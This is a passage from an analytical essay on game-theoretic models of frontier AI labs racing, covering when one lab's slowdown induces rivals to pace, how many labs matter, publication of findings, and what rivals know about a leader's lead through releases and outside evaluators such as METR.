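Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a more hopeful answer in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them teach, competitors should slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, and all the firms may end up better off. This at least fits the large-prize side of Gan's condition, because the firms in the model believe that being first is enormously valuable. Both results depend on a believable commitment, which Gan builds in by fixing the restrained lab's research share and letting the others respond.

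### How much one lab's restraint achieves

To measure the effect of larger slowdowns, Gan held one of the three labs at a low research share and calculated the best responses of the other two. Gan then compared the result with a rule holding all three labs to the same share. Without restraint, all three would have a research share of 50%, and the probability of catastrophe would be 75%.

| Restrained lab's research share | Each rival's share | Probability of catastrophe, one lab restrained | Probability of catastrophe, all restrained | Part of the common rule's benefit achieved |
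|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

When one lab almost stops its capability research, its two rivals slow down only a little. They still put 35% of their computing power into capability research, rather than 50%, and finish about two months later than they would have. The lab's restraint lowers the probability of catastrophe by 18 points. About 14 of those points come from the restrained lab's own systems and only four from its rivals' response, since the probability would have been about 61% had the rivals stayed at 50%. A common rule under which all three labs accept a delay of up to a year does more for safety than one lab nearly stopping, and lowers the probability to 47%.

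Part of the shortfall arises because the benefit is measured as a change in the probability of survival. One lab's near-halt achieves about 41% of the common rule's cut in cumulative hazard, more than the lab's one-third share of the industry. But making one lab safe raises that probability less when the other two remain very dangerous.

Gan doesn't report how the restraint changes each lab's payoff, but it can be calculated from the formulas. In this scenario, the lab restrained to 0.06% finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1%. Although it is more likely to survive, its expected payoff drops by roughly a fifth, while each rival's about doubles. If all three labs had slowed to 0.06%, every lab's payoff would have more than tripled.

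A voluntary promise by all three labs to slow down wouldn't last either. At the common rule's slow pace, another month of delay saves only 0.25%, far below the racing hurdle, so each lab would gain by speeding up again. The White House Accord, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, doesn't change that incentive because it doesn't limit speed.

How much one lab's restraint reduces the risk of catastrophe also depends on how the labs' risks combine. In Gan's model, each lab adds its own risk, so restraint by one always removes some of the total. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes instead that the probability of catastrophe depends only on the least restrained competitor. Under that assumption, a lab that takes more care than the others lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer.

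Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, also let the hazard depend only on the most advanced system, but they reach a better result because their firms can react to each other. Each of two firms advances until it decides to stop for good, and each sees immediately when the other stops. If one stops early on, the other continues alone for a while. Once the technology is dangerous enough, the second firm stops as soon as the first does, because the hazard of going further outweighs the extra profit even when its rival is standing still. A footnote extends the argument to more than two firms. Gan's labs cannot respond this way, because each chooses one research share for the whole takeoff period. Gan's model is therefore probably too pessimistic about rivals that can watch a slowdown happen, and it certainly leaves out a rival that catches up first and then slows.

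Labs in the model also can't choose their safety share, so it leaves out the mildest kind of slowdown, in which a lab moves people or chips to safety work. When Gan raises the safety share of all three labs from 5% to 25% of computing power, they raise capability research from 50% to 75%, which leaves nothing for customers. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. A real lab would find that response difficult because it needs revenue during those months, while Gan's labs care only about what they have at the end.

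### The number of labs

Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams usually makes a race more dangerous. Gan gets a similar result in the main version of the contest.

| Racing labs | Hurdle for a month's delay | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

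The 95% figure is the most a lab can spend after setting aside 5% for safety, so it also depends on the assumption that labs don't need customers. The figures for two and four labs follow from the settings that make three labs choose 50%, so they are no better supported than those settings.

Extra labs raise the hurdle because there are more rivals to take the prize from, and because each lab's own systems account for a smaller part of the total danger. The second reason depends on Gan's assumption that the industry's total hazard at any given research share is the same however many labs there are. This assumption isolates the effect of competition, but it is odd because it means that adding a fourth lab makes each of the other three less dangerous.

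If the number of competitors doesn't change how dangerous each lab's systems are, adding labs doesn't necessarily speed up research. With a prize worth 3*B*, the hurdle is highest at three labs, then falls to about 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. Beyond three labs, splitting the prize more ways outweighs the added incentive of having another rival to beat, so each lab does slightly less research. The total danger still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five, because more labs could cause a catastrophe.

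In both versions a new lab brings its own computing power. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms instead share a fixed pool, and more of it goes to speed as more firms join. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in the UChicago Harris account that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so the firm may as well try to win.

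In this model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up the technology's arrival. It can also make development safer if there are fewer firms than the critical number, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. Once the number of firms passes that point, more resources increase the danger. This complicates any plan to slow a rival by restricting its chips, since the rival might use the chips it still has for speed instead of safety.

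Polborn, one of the three, had earlier found the reverse in a 2025 model. In that model, two competitors are the worst case and each additional one reduces recklessness, provided that no competitor values winning more than avoiding catastrophe. If the prize is worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe and the contest strongly favours the most powerful technology, the model's formula gives a probability of catastrophe of about 42% with two competitors, 32% with five and 21% with ten.

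A competitor that takes more risk than the rest adds to the danger by itself, and it would suffer the whole catastrophe no matter how many others died with it. The harm it can expect from being reckless therefore stays about the same as the field grows, while the benefit shrinks, because a small advantage is less likely to beat nine rivals than one. In Gan's main version, by contrast, a lab takes a smaller share of the danger into account each time a competitor joins.

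Neither assumption is obviously right for frontier AI. If the main worry is that the most advanced system escapes control, the danger depends mostly on the leading lab, as in Polborn's model. If several labs have systems that could each cause a catastrophe, the dangers add up, which favours Gan's version with a fixed hazard per lab. Competition for a limited supply of chips and researchers is closer to the fixed pool. A leader deciding whether to slow down can probably learn more from how much each rival could gain by overtaking than from the number of rivals.

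### Publishing every finding at once

Gan also considers what would happen if every lab published its capability findings immediately. All the labs would work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead and they would stop competing for the prize. Each lab's research would also change everyone's capability and danger by the same proportion. A lab deciding whether to speed up would therefore weigh all the added danger against all the time gained, as a common rule does, and would accept a month's delay whenever it lowered the risk of catastrophe by 0.25%.

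Removing the contest alone would reduce the danger slightly less than the common rule would. If the prize went to a lab at random, three labs with separate frontiers would put 0.33% of their computing power into research, and the probability of catastrophe would be 12%, against 6% under the common rule. If the labs still competed for the prize but each counted all the danger it caused, they would put 3.1% into research, and the probability would be 33%. The contest therefore explains most of the racing in this scenario, though its share depends on whether it is removed before or after the other cause, the labs' failure to count all the danger they create. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule, and removing it second closes 39%. The average is 65%, or 44% if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is only 25%.

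Real publication would fall well short of this. If labs published with a delay, each would keep a head start equal to the delay, and even three months would multiply its odds against a rival by about 1.25. Labs could also keep their best research private, which would bring the contest back. The result assumes that every lab publishes, so it doesn't support a leader publishing its findings while its rivals keep theirs private. Published findings would also reach foreign labs, which the model leaves out. That omission is serious for an American leader worried about China, because limiting publication to domestic labs would require keeping the findings from leaking abroad.

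## Races over time: when a follower catches up and then joins the restraint

Unlike Gan's labs, real firms can watch a rival slow down and then respond. Economists have studied such races since the early 1980s. Their models were about patents, and the worst that could happen to a firm was to spend money and lose the race.

### Close followers and distant ones

*Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) starts with the example of a running race. Running is painful, especially at speed, so a runner who is well behind may see no point in trying. The leader can then win at a comfortable pace.

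*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that even a tiny head start can make the follower drop out immediately, which economists call pre-emption. Suppose two firms do research at the same fixed rate, experience makes a discovery more likely, and both would lose money if both kept going to the end. The leader will be the first to have enough experience that staying in is worthwhile even against a competitor. The follower can foresee that it will have to quit at that point, so it quits at the beginning.

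A tiny head start can fail to deter a follower that has some way of getting ahead. In another model in the same paper, firms see each other's efforts only after a delay, and each period a firm can advance one step, or two steps at more than twice the cost. If two firms are level near the finish, both take two steps. A firm two or more steps behind gives up, and the leader continues at one step per period.

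When the follower is one step behind, both firms randomise. If the follower always gave up, the leader would relax, and the follower could then draw level with a burst of effort. For example, suppose the leader is one step from the finish, the patent is worth 10, one step costs 0.8 and two steps cost 2. In equilibrium, the leader relaxes 40% of the time and the follower tries to catch up 24% of the time.

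Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that who gives up depends on how far each firm is from the finish, how much it values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress. A firm that wants the prize badly enough can therefore be behind and still make the front-runner quit.

Followers are less likely to quit outright when progress depends partly on luck. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader works harder than the follower and that both increase their efforts as the gap closes. Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found much the same in a two-stage race. Both firms speed up when the follower catches up, because the former leader has more to lose and the follower has more to win. In their simulations, no firm worked harder after falling behind.

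For AI, these models predict that a slowdown that cuts a lead from ten months to two will make the follower push harder, and the leader too once it resumes. This prediction deserves less weight for two reasons. First, the loser of a patent race gets nothing, but an AI developer some months behind can still sell its products, which is probably why Chinese developers haven't dropped out. Second, the models leave out any reason to fear a rival's success other than losing the prize.

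### Laggards that gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds the risk of a disaster that harms both sides. Two states compete to deploy a powerful technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state is at one of three levels of knowledge and has some chance of moving up a level in each period. At the top level, the technology is safe. Before then, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely both to win the contest and to cause a disaster. As in the first race model, enmity determines how bad losing is compared with a disaster.

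How the laggard behaves depends on its enmity and on how well its inferior technology works. In one example, a well-understood version carries a 1% risk of disaster each time a state deploys it, and the most powerful version carries 11%. The paper's conditions imply that below an enmity of about 0.13, both states can hold off until one has mastered the technology. At moderate enmity, the laggard waits until it has caught up, and then both deploy the weaker version, so catching up makes the race more dangerous.

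At high enmity, a laggard with a reasonable chance of winning deploys at once and accepts the 11% risk, because it has no safer version. If it caught up, it could get the same performance at a 1% risk, so in this case a close race is safer than an unequal one. Stafford and colleagues compare this laggard to a runner who is too far behind to win fairly but close enough to win by cutting a corner.

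The speed of research is fixed in this model, so the leader can slow down only by holding back a deployment. Waiting gives the laggard time to catch up. The leader is willing to wait if it expects both developers to be careful once they are level. If it expects recklessness at that point, it may deploy early to end the race before the laggard catches up.

### The pacing strategy

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, centres on that expectation. Fudenberg also worked on the 1983 patent models. In the new model, two firms choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm can pause and start again, whereas in their *Racing to Ruin* stopping is final.

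A safety threshold represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, and it rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard that grows or stays the same as the gap widens. If development pauses above the threshold, the existing system remains dangerous until the threshold catches up.

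A firm's profit at any moment is e^(α*A* − β*B*), where *A* is its own capability and *B* is its rival's. Because α is larger than β, a firm's own progress raises its profit more than equal progress by its rival lowers it. The race has no finish line, but a disaster ends both firms' profits for good.

In Fudenberg and Koh's "pacing profile", a firm that is behind always races until it catches up. The leader chooses when to start waiting, which may be immediately, after more racing, or never. Waiting means advancing at speed *g* if the leader is on the threshold and pausing if it is above. Once the firms are level on the threshold, both advance at speed *g* from then on. If they are level above the threshold, both pause until safety catches up, unless safety is so far behind that the wait isn't worth it, in which case both race.

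Under this strategy of restraint, the follower races to catch up because going slower would lengthen the leader's wait and make waiting less attractive. The same rule protects the restraint once it is mutual. If one firm breaks away from a tie, the other immediately races after it, so the first firm never gets a lead worth having.

### Three levels of danger

Whether firms can sustain pacing depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual, changing hazard.

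| Effective hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Always racing; no lasting joint pacing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Always racing, and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing; always racing is not an equilibrium |

The cutoffs come from comparing the danger of racing with the growth lost by pacing. A racing firm advances 1 − *g* faster than a pacing one. If both race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), since the rival's progress offsets part of the gain. When the effective hazard is below that amount, both firms are better off racing. By racing, either firm can guarantee itself at least the joint-racing payoff whatever the other does, so pacing can't last.

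A leader gives up more by pacing when its rival will race regardless. It loses the full (1 − *g*)α, because the rival's progress hurts it whether or not it paces. When the effective hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)α, even a short time on the threshold is worth the lost growth, so the leader slows down even though its rival never will.

Between the cutoffs, slowing is worthwhile only if the rival eventually slows too, so this is again an assurance game. When firms are level, this model has no equivalent of the prisoner's dilemma, because a firm that sees its rival speed up can respond before falling behind. If firms could hide their progress for long enough, they would again be tempted to pull ahead.

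### The same slowdown with two endings

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle case with α = 2, β = 1, a discount rate of 3 and a safety threshold that rises at half of full speed. These values give cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is set at 0.9. The leader's capability is 0.20, exactly at the threshold, and the follower's is 0.10. If the leader paces while the follower races, the gap closes at a rate of 0.5, so the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time.

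The leader's payoff, per unit of its initial profit, depends on what happens next. Fudenberg and Koh report the first two figures below, and the third follows from a formula in their appendix.

| Leader | Follower | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Races from the start | Always races | 0.3448 |
| Paces until level, then races | Always races | 0.3396 |
| Paces throughout | Races until level, then paces | 0.3699 |

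If the follower never stops racing, the leader gains a short period of safety by slowing down but loses its lead, and its payoff falls by 1.5%. If the follower also slows down once it has caught up, neither firm is ever in danger again and the leader's payoff rises by 7%. With these numbers, a leader that can resume racing if the follower doesn't slow down should slow down when it thinks there is at least a 17% chance that the follower will join it. The parameters are only illustrative, though, and Fudenberg and Koh chose the hazard so that it would fall between the cutoffs.

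Until the firms are level, a follower that will later join the restraint acts exactly like one that never will. A rival that keeps racing in the months after a slowdown may be refusing to cooperate, or it may be catching up before it joins. Early reactions are therefore poor evidence of how a slowdown will turn out.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a bigger lead lets the leader be more careful, but in this example it makes the leader less willing to wait, because the benefits of joint pacing begin only after the follower has caught up. With a lead above about 0.29, the leader does better by racing forever than by starting to wait immediately, even if it is certain that the follower will pace after catching up. Above the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold paces however far ahead it is.

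In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader above the threshold does best to race briefly and then pause. The follower catches up during the pause, and both remain paused until safety catches up with their capabilities. A leader that is racing now may therefore still be willing to slow down later.

### What makes pacing easier

Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patience all favour pacing. Faster safety progress makes racing less dangerous, because the firms don't get as far above the threshold, but it also means that firms give up less by pacing, because they can advance faster while on the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the second effect is at least as strong as the first. If safety advanced at 0.7 instead of 0.5 in the example above, the effective hazard would fall from 0.9 to about 0.62, but the upper cutoff would fall further, from 1 to 0.6, and always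 racing would no longer be an equilibrium.

Even if safety advances at nearly the full speed of development, always racing remains an equilibrium when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold and the slope is gentle enough.

Patience helps because the worst hazards of a race come late, and a patient firm gives them more weight. If the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, patience does not change the cutoffs.

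Firms can also hold each other to pacing with a harsher threat, to race forever if either departs from the agreed path. If the firms start tied on the threshold and the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat sustains pacing whenever both prefer joint pacing to joint racing at every capability they would reach. The limit on the hazard makes the threat believable, because a firm might not want to carry it out if the hazard were higher.

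The harsher threat seems unwise to rely on in practice, because a single false alarm would end restraint permanently. Under the pacing profile, the firm that has fallen behind catches up, and both firms can then return to the threshold.

### Two firms, a known hazard and steady safety progress

With two firms, the leader has to wait for only one follower. The wait equals the lead divided by 1 − *g*. If safety advances at half speed, an American rival three and a half months behind would catch up after seven months, but a Chinese developer eight months behind would need 16. For the last nine of those months, the two American firms would have to keep to the slower pace while the Chinese developer caught up, and trust that it would join the restraint when it did. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also models two players, but acknowledges that the real race may include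 private companies and smaller states.

Extra racers don't always make a race more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues find that with three states, two leaders and one laggard are safer than either a single leader or a three-way tie at some intermediate values of enmity and technical performance. But they study deployment by states that can't change the speed of their research, so this is little evidence about whether a third lab would join two that were pacing.

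The assumption that both firms know the hazard is probably harder to defend. Suppose the follower in the example thinks the effective hazard is 0.3, while the leader thinks it is 0.9. The follower then values joint racing at about 0.43 and joint pacing at only 0.40, so it keeps racing after it catches up, even if it fully understands the game and has no hostility towards the leader. The firms could also agree about the hazard but disagree about where the threshold is. A follower that believes current systems are well below the threshold has no reason to hold back yet, even under the pacing profile.

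Finally, the model assumes that the threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do. If a leader slows down by moving people from capability work to safety, as Anthropic did, safety should advance faster. The model would then understate the value of slowing down, though the rival would share the benefit without giving up any capability work of its own. But some safety research needs the most capable models, so a long pause could delay it, and the model would then overstate the value of slowing down.

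*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* suggests letting each player choose how much to invest in safety research. Players that invest different amounts would then face different risks from their own systems. This could add a motive for racing, because a player that thinks its AI is safer than its rival's may conclude that winning the race itself is the safest outcome.

Better safety can also encourage recklessness. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with an enmity of 0.3, neither state deploys its most powerful version before mastering the technology if that version carries a disaster risk above about 20%. If researchers get the risk below about 17%, each state deploys that version at once, whether ahead, behind or level, and the overall danger can rise. Firms that keep to Fudenberg and Koh's pacing profile avoid this once they are level on the threshold, because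 they advance only as far as each gain in safety allows.

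## What rivals know about the leader's margin

In the pacing model, each firm always sees how capable the other is and how fast it is moving. Real developers see much less. A follower that hears of a slowdown would want to know how far its own projects will get and how soon, whether the leader has really slowed, and how good the leader's best system is, released or not.

A rival can know a lot about one part of the leader's position and almost nothing about the others. Anthropic's announcement that it was delaying pretraining gave rivals some idea of its speed, but little idea of how strong its unreleased models were. The mistakes a rival makes depend on what it doesn't know. If it underestimates the lead, it may cut its testing to win a race it can't win. If it doubts that the leader has slowed down, it may keep racing even though it would rather slow down too.

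### Where the information comes from

Rivals learn the most from the leader's products, because they can run whatever tests they like on a model that is on sale. But public benchmarks understate how far behind followers are. *How far behind are open models* compared open-weight models with the best closed ones on 17 benchmarks. The open models were roughly eight to ten months behind on the eight private benchmarks, but only four to six months behind on the nine public ones. A follower that relied on public benchmarks would underestimate its lag by about four months.

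*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. It used largely software tasks from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and found that models' time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The researchers tested only public models.

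Some outside evaluators see more than customers do. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments, but no Chinese developers. Chinese followers can read what METR publishes about American leaders, while the Americans get nothing comparable about Chinese developers.

Staff who change employers know which methods worked and how the next model was doing when they left, although this knowledge soon goes out of date. Leaks provide less complete information. In 2026, leaked material indicated that Anthropic's Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models, larger and more capable than its Opus line. Rivals could learn from this roughly what kind of model to expect, but not how much computing power had gone into it.

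Espionage can show rivals how far ahead the leader is and help them catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two. Copying a leader's released models has similar effects.

### The gap between internal and released models

The deployment lag is the time between a developer building a model internally and others being able to see it. In 2026, METR got an unusually close look at what one leader, Anthropic, had not yet released. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team studied the company for 11 weeks between August and October. The team reviewed data on computing power, staffing, and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models.

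METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. If the rate did double, Anthropic now keeps as much progress out of rivals' sight by holding a model back for two months as it once did by holding one back for four. Even at the general rate that Kinniment and colleagues found, time horizons grow by almost half in two months.

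METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives rivals a conclusion but discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave competitors unable to check how large the lead is.

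Rivals also get the information late. METR agreed on 5 November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July had been low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A rival reading the review learned what state Anthropic's models had been in 16 weeks earlier.

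### When knowing the gap adds to the danger

Emery-Xu and colleagues asked whether a race is safer when rivals know each other's capabilities. Their model is the 2013 race between two states, with luck added. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, the first state's chance of winning is

1/(1 + e^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))),

where *m* is decisiveness, or how much a small lead matters. At *m* = 0, the race is a coin toss. Suppose complete safety would delay a developer by ten months. At a decisiveness of 6, a developer one month ahead after its precautions would win 65% of the time, and one five months ahead would win 95% of the time.

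When capabilities are public knowledge, states that are far apart compete less, but states that are close cut their precautions to get ahead. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with the maximum capability, µ, at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than each state knowing only its own capability if decisiveness is above about 6, and less dangerous below that. A state that knows nobody's capability, including its own, is always at least as safe as one that knows only its own.

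Luck matters more in the public case because the leader wins narrowly there. It takes as many precautions as it can without falling behind, so a little luck makes its victory much less certain. It then gains less from cutting corners, and both sides quickly become more careful. A winner that couldn't see its rival usually has a wider margin, so the same amount of luck changes its behaviour less.

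The crossover at 6 depends on the model's parameters. With µ at 1.44, the 2013 formulas put the chance of disaster at 49% whether capabilities are public or private once luck is removed, so publicity hardly matters. With µ at 3, they give 27% when capabilities are public and 13% when they are private.

The AI race may not be decisive enough for publicity to be harmful. In Gan's contest, a month's head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning by only 1.08. On the scale used here, decisiveness would then reach 6 only if complete safety took about 80 months, so on those numbers publicity would make the race safer. But Gan chose that multiplier to reproduce a scenario, and a race in which AI speeds up its own development might be much more decisive.

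These results are averages over many possible races, while a particular leader knows roughly which race it is in. A leader that wants to slow down would benefit from proving that its lead is large, since the follower would then have less reason to cut corners, but it would prefer to hide a small lead. Rivals may therefore take silence as a sign of a small lead, although a leader far ahead might also stay silent to avoid helping them.

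### Missiles, satellites and mistaken estimates

Claiming a lead without proof can backfire. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to persuade the United States that it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961, the Americans had 40 intercontinental missiles and knew the Soviets had four.

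This fits one argument for openness, made by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager in *Information in risky technology races*, that public knowledge keeps a competitor from racing in the mistaken belief that it is behind. But correcting a mistake about a rival may not stop a programme that has already started. The United States had learned by 1961 that it was not behind, yet it had over 1,000 missiles by 1965. Similarly, Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail, but the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's failure had become apparent.

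The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 is the paper's example of the danger from a small, publicly known gap. President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority, but after the launch he pushed the delayed American satellite project forward. The United States launched its first satellite four months after Sputnik.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use South Africa as their example of a small gap that stayed private. It secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without prompting rivals to follow. It's hard to see why that gap counts as small, since both superpowers had been nuclear-armed for about 30 years when South Africa built its first weapon. The case shows that secrecy can prevent a reaction, but it is weak evidence about close races.

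### Stopping first or second

In these races, the competitors choose once and can't respond to each other. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, is instead about whether a firm knows that its rival has stopped. Stopping is final in this model, and the danger disappears when both firms have stopped.

When the hazard is low compared with the profit from advancing, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does. When the hazard is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the hazard first equals the rate at which a firm could raise its profits by advancing past a rival that stands still. A firm at that point can stop, knowing that the other will see this and stop too. The firms may still go further than a monopolist would.

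Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped first falls behind and is still exposed to the danger its rival is creating. The table applies their formulas to their own example, taking the unit of time to be a year. A firm's profits grow at 50% a year from its own progress and shrink at 25% a year from its rival's. The discount rate is 10% a year, and the hazard rate is 1 a year, which leaves a 37% chance of surviving a year of racing. Payoffs are in years of current profit.

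| Average delay before a rival notices | Payoff from stopping first | Payoff from stopping on news of the rival's stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| 3 months | 7.7 | 8.9 |
| 1 year | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| 15 years | 1.2 | 2.5 |

Each firm gets 10 if both stop at the same moment and about 1.2 if both race forever. Stopping first is far better than racing forever at any delay up to a year, but stopping second is better still. Each firm would therefore like to hold out a little longer in the hope that the other stops first, which economists call a war of attrition.

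Faster monitoring shortens the race because a firm gains less by holding out when news travels quickly. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under some conditions on profits and hazards, once monitoring is fast enough, firms overshoot the ceiling on average by an amount at most proportional to the monitoring delay. When monitoring is slow enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, although there are still equilibria in which both firms stop.

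In the example, the dividing line is an average delay of 15 years. It falls to about five years if the hazard is only just above the level at which firms want to stop together, and to about one year if the discount rate is also 50%. A deployment lag of a few months wouldn't by itself keep two such firms racing forever. This is reassuring, but it depends on both firms recognising the danger and on the danger ending when they stop.

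### A rival that might never stop

Fudenberg and Koh next assume each firm suspects that its rival is irrational and will never stop. Trust here means the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational. For AI, the more realistic worry may be a rival that doesn't believe in the danger, which would also never stop.

Suppose the average delay is two years. If trust is below about 9% in the example, every equilibrium ends in racing forever. Between 9% and 17%, both immediate stopping and endless racing are equilibria. In that range, the firms can stop together on an agreed date, but neither will stop first. Above 17%, a firm will stop first if it thinks its rival is too likely to hold out, so two rational firms become less likely to race forever as trust rises.

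With a one-month delay, the middle range disappears and the dividing line is about 5%. If each firm gives its rival a 50% chance of being rational, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 0.3%. These thresholds are so low because racing in this example is close to suicidal, and the firms would need to trust each other more if racing were less dangerous.

Better monitoring can also make things worse. A firm due to stop on an agreed date may be tempted to keep going until it sees that the other has stopped, and it loses less by waiting when news arrives quickly. If trust is 8%, the firms in the example can stop together when the average delay in learning that the other has stopped is longer than about 2.3 years. Between seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium is a race to ruin. Below seven months, stopping becomes possible again because a firm that stops first can expect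 a quick response.

Real slowdowns are usually reversible, and Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that their ceiling wouldn't apply to those. The threat to resume could help firms stop earlier, but it could also sustain a race beyond the ceiling. Fudenberg and Koh also conjecture that if a second firm near the frontier adds to the danger, one firm's stop might encourage the other to race for longer by making racing safer.

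### Secret progress between releases

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed deployment lag to the pacing model. A new AI model earns profits, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only after the lag. A firm that breaks away from joint pacing can therefore race unseen for the whole lag. If safety advances at half of full speed, the firm's lead is half the lag by the time its rival finds out, and the rival can't close that gap by racing at the same speed.

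When the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, joint pacing fails at every lag because both firms would rather race. When the hazard is at or above the upper cutoff, joint pacing survives at every lag because neither firm would benefit from breaking away, even if its rival kept pacing and never retaliated. Between the cutoffs, as long as the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, joint pacing survives only up to a critical lag.

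The next table shows that lag, calculated from their formula with the profit, discount and safety rates from their earlier example and a hazard that is the same at every distance above the threshold. The cutoffs are again 0.5 and 1.

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which joint pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | Fails at any lag |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

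The follower in the earlier example took 0.2 units of time to catch up with a pacing leader. At a hazard of 0.7, firms could sustain joint pacing with a lag that long, but at 0.6 the lag would have to be less than half as long. Shortening the lag therefore helps most when the danger is serious but not overwhelming. It makes joint pacing possible but not certain, because joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag.

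Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, and suggest that one way to do this is to have evaluators such as METR work inside the companies. They assume that an AI model is harmless until deployment, which is questionable because a developer's own research agents may be dangerous before then. If so, a firm racing in secret would run the risk before it earned the profit, and cheating would probably be less attractive than in their analysis.

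### Knowing the position and knowing the pace

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, whereas Fudenberg and Koh usually find that it helps. The results are compatible because they concern different kinds of knowledge. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, teams learn their positions and then choose their precautions once, so they can use the information only to work out how much safety they must give up to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm learns whether its rival is still holding back and can make its own restraint depend on that. Emery-Xu and colleagues also point out that information plays a different role when competitors can base their strategies on each other's behaviour.

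A leader that wants others to match its slowdown is therefore safer proving that it has slowed than publishing exactly how far ahead it is. An evaluator could confirm that a company hadn't started a large training run, or was using a new model only for permitted work, without publishing test scores or methods. Most of what Anthropic redacted to avoid helping competitors could probably then stay secret. Publishing scores for internal models would also reveal the leader's pace, but a follower that saw only a small lead might be tempted to take less care over safety.

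Joint pacing requires some information about position, because the follower is supposed to race until it is level with the leader and then slow down. If the follower can see only released models, it may slow down when it matches the leader's latest product, then discover from the next release that it was still months behind. It could easily mistake that for cheating. An evaluator with access to both companies could prevent this by telling them when they were level, without revealing the size of the gap before then.

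## A slowdown as a signal that the leader has found a danger

A follower that thinks the danger is low may keep racing even if it understands the strategic situation well. A slowdown by the leader could change its mind, because the leader is usually the first to train a model at a new level of capability and see how it behaves. But the follower also has reason to suspect that the leader is short of chips, behind schedule, or seeking publicity or regulation that would burden its competitors.

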